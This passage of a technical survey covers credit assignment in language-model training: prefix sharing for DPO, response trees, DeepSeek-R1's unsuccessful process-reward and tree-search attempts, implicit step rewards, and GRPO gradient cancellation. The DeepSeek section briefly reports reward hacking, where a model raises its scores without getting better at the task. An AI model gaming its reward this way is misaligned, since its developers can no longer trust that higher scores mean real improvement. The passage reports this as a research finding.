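Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, measured how much of this saving DPO training can achieve when the shared text is the prompt. Ordinary DPO code gives the model two sequences, each with its own copy of the prompt. Wang and Hegde instead put the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response into one sequence. They change the attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can use at each position, so that the model can't use the preferred response when it processes the rejected one. They also restart the rejected response's position numbers from the end of the prompt.

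Using one copy of the prompt for both responses doesn't change the result, because the model's internal representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two copies of the prompt would have had identical representations. At each position in a response, the model still uses the prompt and the earlier part of the same response, with the same position numbers, so the log-probabilities, the loss and the gradient are the same apart from rounding.

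The table compares training speed on eight H100 GPUs with that of FlashAttention-3, a fast implementation of attention that doesn't easily support custom masks. Packing means putting several training examples into one long sequence. The "ideal" column applies the formula above to each dataset's median ratio of prompt to response length.

| Dataset | Median length in tokens | Prompt-to-response ratio | Ideal speed-up | Measured | Measured, both methods with packing |
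|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafeedback | 409 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara | 1,160 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF | 186 | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO | 872 | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-Helpsteer | 775 | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| TLDR | 416 | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

Short sequences gain little from prefix sharing without packing, because fixed overhead, such as reading the model's weights from memory, takes up a larger share of the time. Packing therefore helps most on HH-RLHF and TLDR.

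The same idea extends to a whole tree if the mask lets each token use only the tokens on its own path from the root. Wang and Hegde point out that Medusa, a method for faster text generation, already uses such a mask to decode several branches at once. The later the responses branch, the more tokens this removes. In Qiu and colleagues' trees, the shared prefix made up only about 14% of a typical response, so storing it once for each pair would remove about 7% of the tokens.

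The prefix cancels from the DPO loss, but the model still has to process it to predict the continuations. In reinforcement learning, the single stored copy of the prefix also has to receive the combined training signal from all its continuations, such as the +0.5 that GRPO gives step A. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and the limit depends on the sign of the advantage, so the code has to apply the limit to each response's term before adding the terms together.

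Faster training also doesn't shorten the time spent generating responses. If generation takes 80% of the total time, making the rest 1.5 times faster saves less than 7% of the total. Prefix sharing is therefore most useful for DPO on a fixed dataset, where a developer generates the responses once and may train on them many times.

### Mistakes that the model later corrects

Unlimited rollouts would remove the noise from a prefix value, but the value would still measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the last step was correct. Suppose a model solves the rectangle problem 95% of the time after step A. After the faulty step B, it notices the error 98% of the time and then solves the problem at the same 95% rate. B's true value is 0.93, 0.02 below A's. A method that keeps only pairs with a large gap would discard this pair, even though A is correct and B is wrong.

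Whether this is a problem depends on the goal. If only the final answer matters, an error that the model almost always fixes does little harm. But fixing it takes extra tokens, which a reward for correctness doesn't count. Someone who wants to know whether the written reasoning is sound would also need a different label.

Models that check their own work are no longer unusual. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to verify steps, reconsider them and try other approaches, although its rewards covered only the final answer and the output format. In one published response, the model expands an equation with nested square roots into a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. The algebra before the interruption is valid, so a judge looking for the first mistake would find none there, even though the model abandoned that approach.

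The researchers also saw the use of the word "wait" increase suddenly during training, but this doesn't show how often a check fixes a real error. In Samanta and colleagues' coding experiment, which used a different model, a fault in the prefix made success less likely but didn't always prevent it.

### Arbitrary step boundaries

The credit that a step receives also depends on where it begins and ends. Suppose one sentence raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and the next lowers it back to 0.5. As separate steps, they have advantages of +0.3 and −0.3, but as a single step they have an advantage of zero, however many rollouts the developer samples. If this combined step is preferred to a sibling, step-level DPO reinforces both sentences, including the one that lowered the chance of success.

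One of the main objections DeepSeek's researchers raise to process reward models is that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. For their own tree search, they prompted the model to mark its steps with tags. Other methods branch every 100 tokens, at uncertain tokens, or between sections of an essay. Tool use has more natural boundaries because each call produces a separate result.

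Some evidence suggests that the size of the unit matters. In Ma and colleagues' dialogue experiments, comparing three turns after the branch point worked better than comparing one. For agents that shop on a simulated website, a method described below did better with one reward per action than with one per token. Neither experiment kept the size of the steps fixed and moved only their boundaries, which would be the most direct test.

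### Prefixes from an older model

A response tree can become outdated as training changes the model that wrote it. The model may stop writing some of the prefixes, and its chance of success after the others may change. The probability of a long prefix can change quickly. If the log-probability of each token in a 600-token prefix falls by an average of only 0.005, the whole prefix becomes about 20 times less likely. The exact text was probably rare to begin with, so the practical question is whether the model still reaches similar situations.

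Sampling new trees from the updated model in each round seems to help. It improved results for Xie and colleagues, and for Zhang and colleagues in their safety experiments. But the new trees had new continuations and labels as well as new prefixes. To isolate the effect of outdated prefixes, a researcher could keep the old prefixes and sample new continuations from the current model.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

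*DeepSeek-R1* describes two approaches that did not work well early in the project. The first was the process reward model. The researchers found it hard to define steps and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. They also argued that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns higher scores without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more resources. They concluded that process reward models are useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were limited compared with the extra computation.

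The second approach was Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers used a pretrained value model to guide the search for answers, trained both the language model and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and then repeated the process, much as AlphaZero did for board games. Text has a far larger search space than chess, so they limited how many times the search could extend each node, which could leave the model stuck in a local optimum. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and a fine-grained value model was difficult to train. They found that search with a pretrained value model could improve answers, but using search to improve the model repeatedly remained a significant challenge.

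The account gives no scores for either attempt, and the researchers caution that their failures don't show that the approaches can't work. Large gains are possible without either approach, though. Reinforcement learning with GRPO and independent responses raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Later successes with trees don't directly contradict this account, because many of them use trees differently. Hou and colleagues and Ji and colleagues estimate the value of each step from checked final answers, so they don't need a learned value model to guide generation. They also use their trees to compute advantage estimates for reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek used its search to generate answers for further training.

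*DeepSearch* (2025) is closer to what DeepSeek attempted, since it runs Monte Carlo tree search inside reinforcement learning. It chooses the most promising place to expand from the entire tree instead of working down from the root each time, and it uses the search values to calculate advantages for individual steps. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, learning from the wrong answer that the model had written most confidently gave an average score 0.86 points higher than learning from a wrong answer chosen at random.

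The disagreement is hard to settle because the experiments differ in scale. Most of the successful tree experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A method that helps a small model could require too much compute for a large one. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters also failed even without trees, so its results at one scale may not apply at another either.

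### Reading step values from a DPO model

One alternative to branching is to look for step values in a model trained on ordinary pairs. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the best possible model $\pi^*$, the implicit reward of each token has a precise meaning:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's immediate reward and $V^*$ is the future value of the text so far. If the reward arrives only at the end, the implicit reward of an earlier step is the change in value it causes.

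This value differs from the prefix value used elsewhere. For a final reward $R$, their equations give

$$V^*(x,u) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,u)}\, e^{R(x,u,v)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is large, this value is close to the average reward, and as $\beta$ shrinks it moves toward the best reward that any continuation achieves. In the rectangle tree with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to take each branch, step A has a value of 0.93, although only half its completions succeed. Step B has a value of 0, and the root has a value of 0.86.

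| Part of the tree | Ideal implicit reward |
|---|---|
| Step A | +0.07 |
| Step B | −0.86 |
| A1's ending | +0.07 |
| A2's ending | −0.93 |
| Either ending under B | 0 |

The ideal model attributes A2's failure entirely to its ending and gives the shared step a small positive credit. It attributes both failures that follow B to B itself. This division comes from the rewards of the full responses, without separate labels for the steps.

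A real DPO model may not reach this ideal. To do so, it needs training data that includes comparisons between A and B. The derivation also assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a checker's verdicts do not. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simple beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses, gave better results than ordinary sampling from a DPO model. This is what one would expect if the model's probabilities contain useful values. But in tests by Chen, Liao and colleagues, a trained model's implicit reward ranked steps poorly on new mathematics problems.

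The credit can also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026), a method that learns token credits as DPO proceeds, compared the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training with the top 20% at the end. Only 33.6% were the same, while chance would give 20%. Early credits are therefore a poor guide to later ones, although this doesn't show which are more accurate.

Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, learn values more directly, from responses labelled only as correct or incorrect. They don't need pairs. Alongside the language model, they train an output $g$ that estimates the chance of a correct label given the text so far. The language model, $f$, learns how likely each token is in a correct response, and a frozen model supplies its overall probability $p$. In one version, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a correct label after the next token:

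$$\frac{f \cdot g}{p}$$

In the rectangle tree, the chance of a correct response before the first step is 0.25. Step A appears in half of all responses but in every correct one, so the chance after A is $1 \times 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5$, which is A's prefix value. The method can also use separate labels for each step. According to its authors, it raised performance on GSM8K and MATH by 3% to 10% over existing methods with no added training cost.

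### Implicit step rewards for agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use the token-level reading of DPO to train agents. Their method, iStar, ranks complete attempts at a task by outcome and uses the resulting pairs to train a second model, $\pi_\phi$, with DPO. The reward for an action $a_t$ after a history $h_t$ is then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid x, h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid x, h_t)}$$

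where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest snapshot of the agent. An action gets a positive reward if the second model considers it more likely than the agent did. iStar normalises these rewards over all the actions in a group of attempts and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. It then updates the agent, samples new attempts and trains both models again.

If two attempts contain the same action after the same history, this reward is the same in both. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore keep some positive credit without extra rollouts. Liu and colleagues also argue that training both models on the current agent's attempts keeps the rewards relevant to its behaviour, which would avoid outdated prefixes.

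The table shows success rates on WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. PRIME uses implicit rewards for individual tokens, and GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in the same state.

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
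|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

GiGPO is the closest of these to branching, because it finds shared states among attempts that the agent has already made. iStar's lead over GiGPO is within the variation between runs on WebShop but clearer on VisualSokoban. Liu and colleagues report that iStar generally outperformed the baselines for the same number of GPU-hours, since generating attempts takes most of the time and the second model adds little. They did not compare iStar with a method that samples new continuations from a shared prefix.

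In a separate test on WebShop with one run per setting, rewarding each action gave a success rate of 89.1%, and rewarding each token gave 82.0%. Adding the step rewards to the final reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3%, so how the two rewards are combined also matters.

In SOTOPIA's difficult social situations, the agent's score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points. Over all situations, the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.20 with itself and 8.45 with GPT-4o. SDPO, which restarts conversations from a weak turn, scored 8.56 and 8.13 with a model of the same family and size. But GRPO without any step rewards already scored 9.12 and 8.14 in Liu and colleagues' tests, so most of the difference from SDPO in self-chat probably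 comes from the training algorithm or the test set-up.

### Comparing the gradients of tokens

*GAW-PO* keeps whole-response DPO but reduces the penalty on rejected tokens that seem useful for the preferred response. For each rejected token, it calculates the gradient that would make the token more likely. It compares this with the gradient for the preferred response in the same pair and with the average for all preferred responses in the dataset. If $s_t$ is the larger of the two inner products, the token's weight is

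$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

where the maximum covers all tokens in the same rejected response. A large positive score means that penalising the token would also work against the preferred text, so the token gets a lower weight.

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the most harmful token gets less than three quarters of the usual penalty. The paper reports that random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the gain doesn't come only from a weaker penalty.

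On sibling pairs, these lower weights stop the shared prefix's gradients from cancelling, so training raises the prefix's probability. The increase is likely to be largest where the rejected token's gradient matches that of its copy in the preferred response. This would reinforce the opening whether it is sound or contains a mistake. Masking the prefix would prevent the reinforcement in either case.

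In tests with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and about 209,000 preference pairs, *GAW-PO* averaged 42.0 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.3 for the best rival and 41.0 for DPO. Almost three quarters of the gain over DPO came from two benchmarks, one of varied reasoning tasks and one of programming problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 33.3 to 29.8.

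The difference was much larger when $\beta$ was small, since a small $\beta$ allows the model to move further from the reference. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted method reached its best average, 47.8, which was higher than DPO's result at any $\beta$ tested.

Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run. A developer can reuse them for later runs on the same data, but the *Se-DPO* result suggests that weights from the starting model may become outdated. The paper argues that Step-DPO requires resource-intensive error detection and resampling, but doesn't include it as a baseline. A useful comparison would use the same 63 GPU-hours to make sibling pairs.

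### Cancellation between independent responses

GRPO may already assign finer credit than its formula suggests, even when responses share no exact prefix. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of every token before and after individual GRPO updates in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the response's advantage. Many tokens in successful responses became less likely, and many in failed responses became more likely.

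Their explanation is that each token's update also affects the others. If $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability and $A_k$ is the advantage of the response containing token $k$, then to first order

$$\text{change in } \log p_j \;\approx\; C \sum_{k} \langle g_k, g_j \rangle\, A_k$$

where the sum covers every token in the batch, including $j$ itself, and $C$ is the learning rate divided by the number of tokens. If we consider only the model's last layer, the inner product for two occurrences of the same token is

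$$\langle h_j, h_k\rangle\,(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the context and $p$ is the probability it gives to the token. Two occurrences with a probability of 0.5 have a factor of 0.25, while two with a probability of 0.99 have a factor of 0.0001. The effect is therefore strongest between identical tokens that appear in similar contexts and have low probability.

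When a successful and a failed response both contain such a token, their opposite advantages tend to cancel. Tokens that appear mostly in successful responses keep more of their positive push. In a shared prefix, the contexts are identical, so equal and opposite pushes cancel exactly.

Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update and measured the effect on another token. Low-confidence tokens identical to that token had raised its probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for random tokens. Training only on successful responses mainly reinforced formatting and template words, while GRPO shifted more of the increase in probability to words involved in reasoning.

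The paper also used branching to check the result, by sampling completions before and after individual tokens. The tokens that GRPO had made more likely had a higher average effect on success than those it had made less likely. But the paper plots this difference in thousandths, so the hidden credit appears weak for a typical token.

The hypothesis matters for how developers divide a batch. Cheng and colleagues split 1,024 responses, eight for each prompt, into four smaller batches and update the model after each one. If the split is random, the chance that all eight responses to a prompt land in the same smaller batch is less than 1 in 16,000. They therefore kept those responses together in one version, and balanced the number of successes and failures in another. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

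| Model | GRPO | Same-prompt responses together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The first model's large gain is partly due to stability, because its GRPO baseline collapsed during training. Balancing the rewards also discards some responses, so it requires generating more of them for the same number of updates. Keeping responses together doesn't require this extra generation. It matters for trees too, because an update on A1 without A2 raises the probability of their shared step with nothing to offset it. A method that stores the whole tree as one sequence keeps the responses together automatically.

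### When extra continuations are worth sampling

None of the experiments with iStar, GAW-PO or the two batching changes compares them with branching at equal compute. The best evidence for trees compares them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues' trees did better than independent responses for the same amount of generation, and Lyu and colleagues' method beat GRPO with equal total computation. But the batching changes raised GRPO's scores by 1.7 to 7.2 points, which is similar to many of the gains from trees, so some of the trees' advantage might disappear against GRPO with better batches.

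Branching also requires a way to return to the middle of a response. This is easy with text alone, but an agent that has sent an email or bought a product can't undo that action. Developers can restart a simulation or save its state, although this adds overhead. iStar and the batching changes only need full attempts, so they are better suited to tasks where the agent can't return to an earlier step.

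Where restarting is possible, the value of more continuations depends on whether the outcome is still undecided. If completions from a prefix succeed with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ of them include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a checker outputs only 0 or 1, and each completion of a shared prefix independently scores 1 with probability $p$, then four completions include both scores 88% of the time when $p = 0.5$ but only 19% of the time when $p = 0.95$. When all four get the same score, they provide no sibling preference pairs, and their within-group advantages are all zero.

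In the earlier example of a 600-token prefix with 200-token continuations, four continuations use 800 tokens once the prefix exists, while four new responses use 3,200. A developer could therefore use 3,200 tokens to sample four continuations from each of four existing prefixes. If every continuation has a 50% chance of success, an average of 3.5 of the four groups will contain both successes and failures. If the chance is 95%, the average is only 0.74, which is lower than the 0.88 expected from one group of four new responses to a problem that the model solves half the time. Starting again from the prompt is thus a better use of the same tokens when the outcome is nearly settled by a late branch point.
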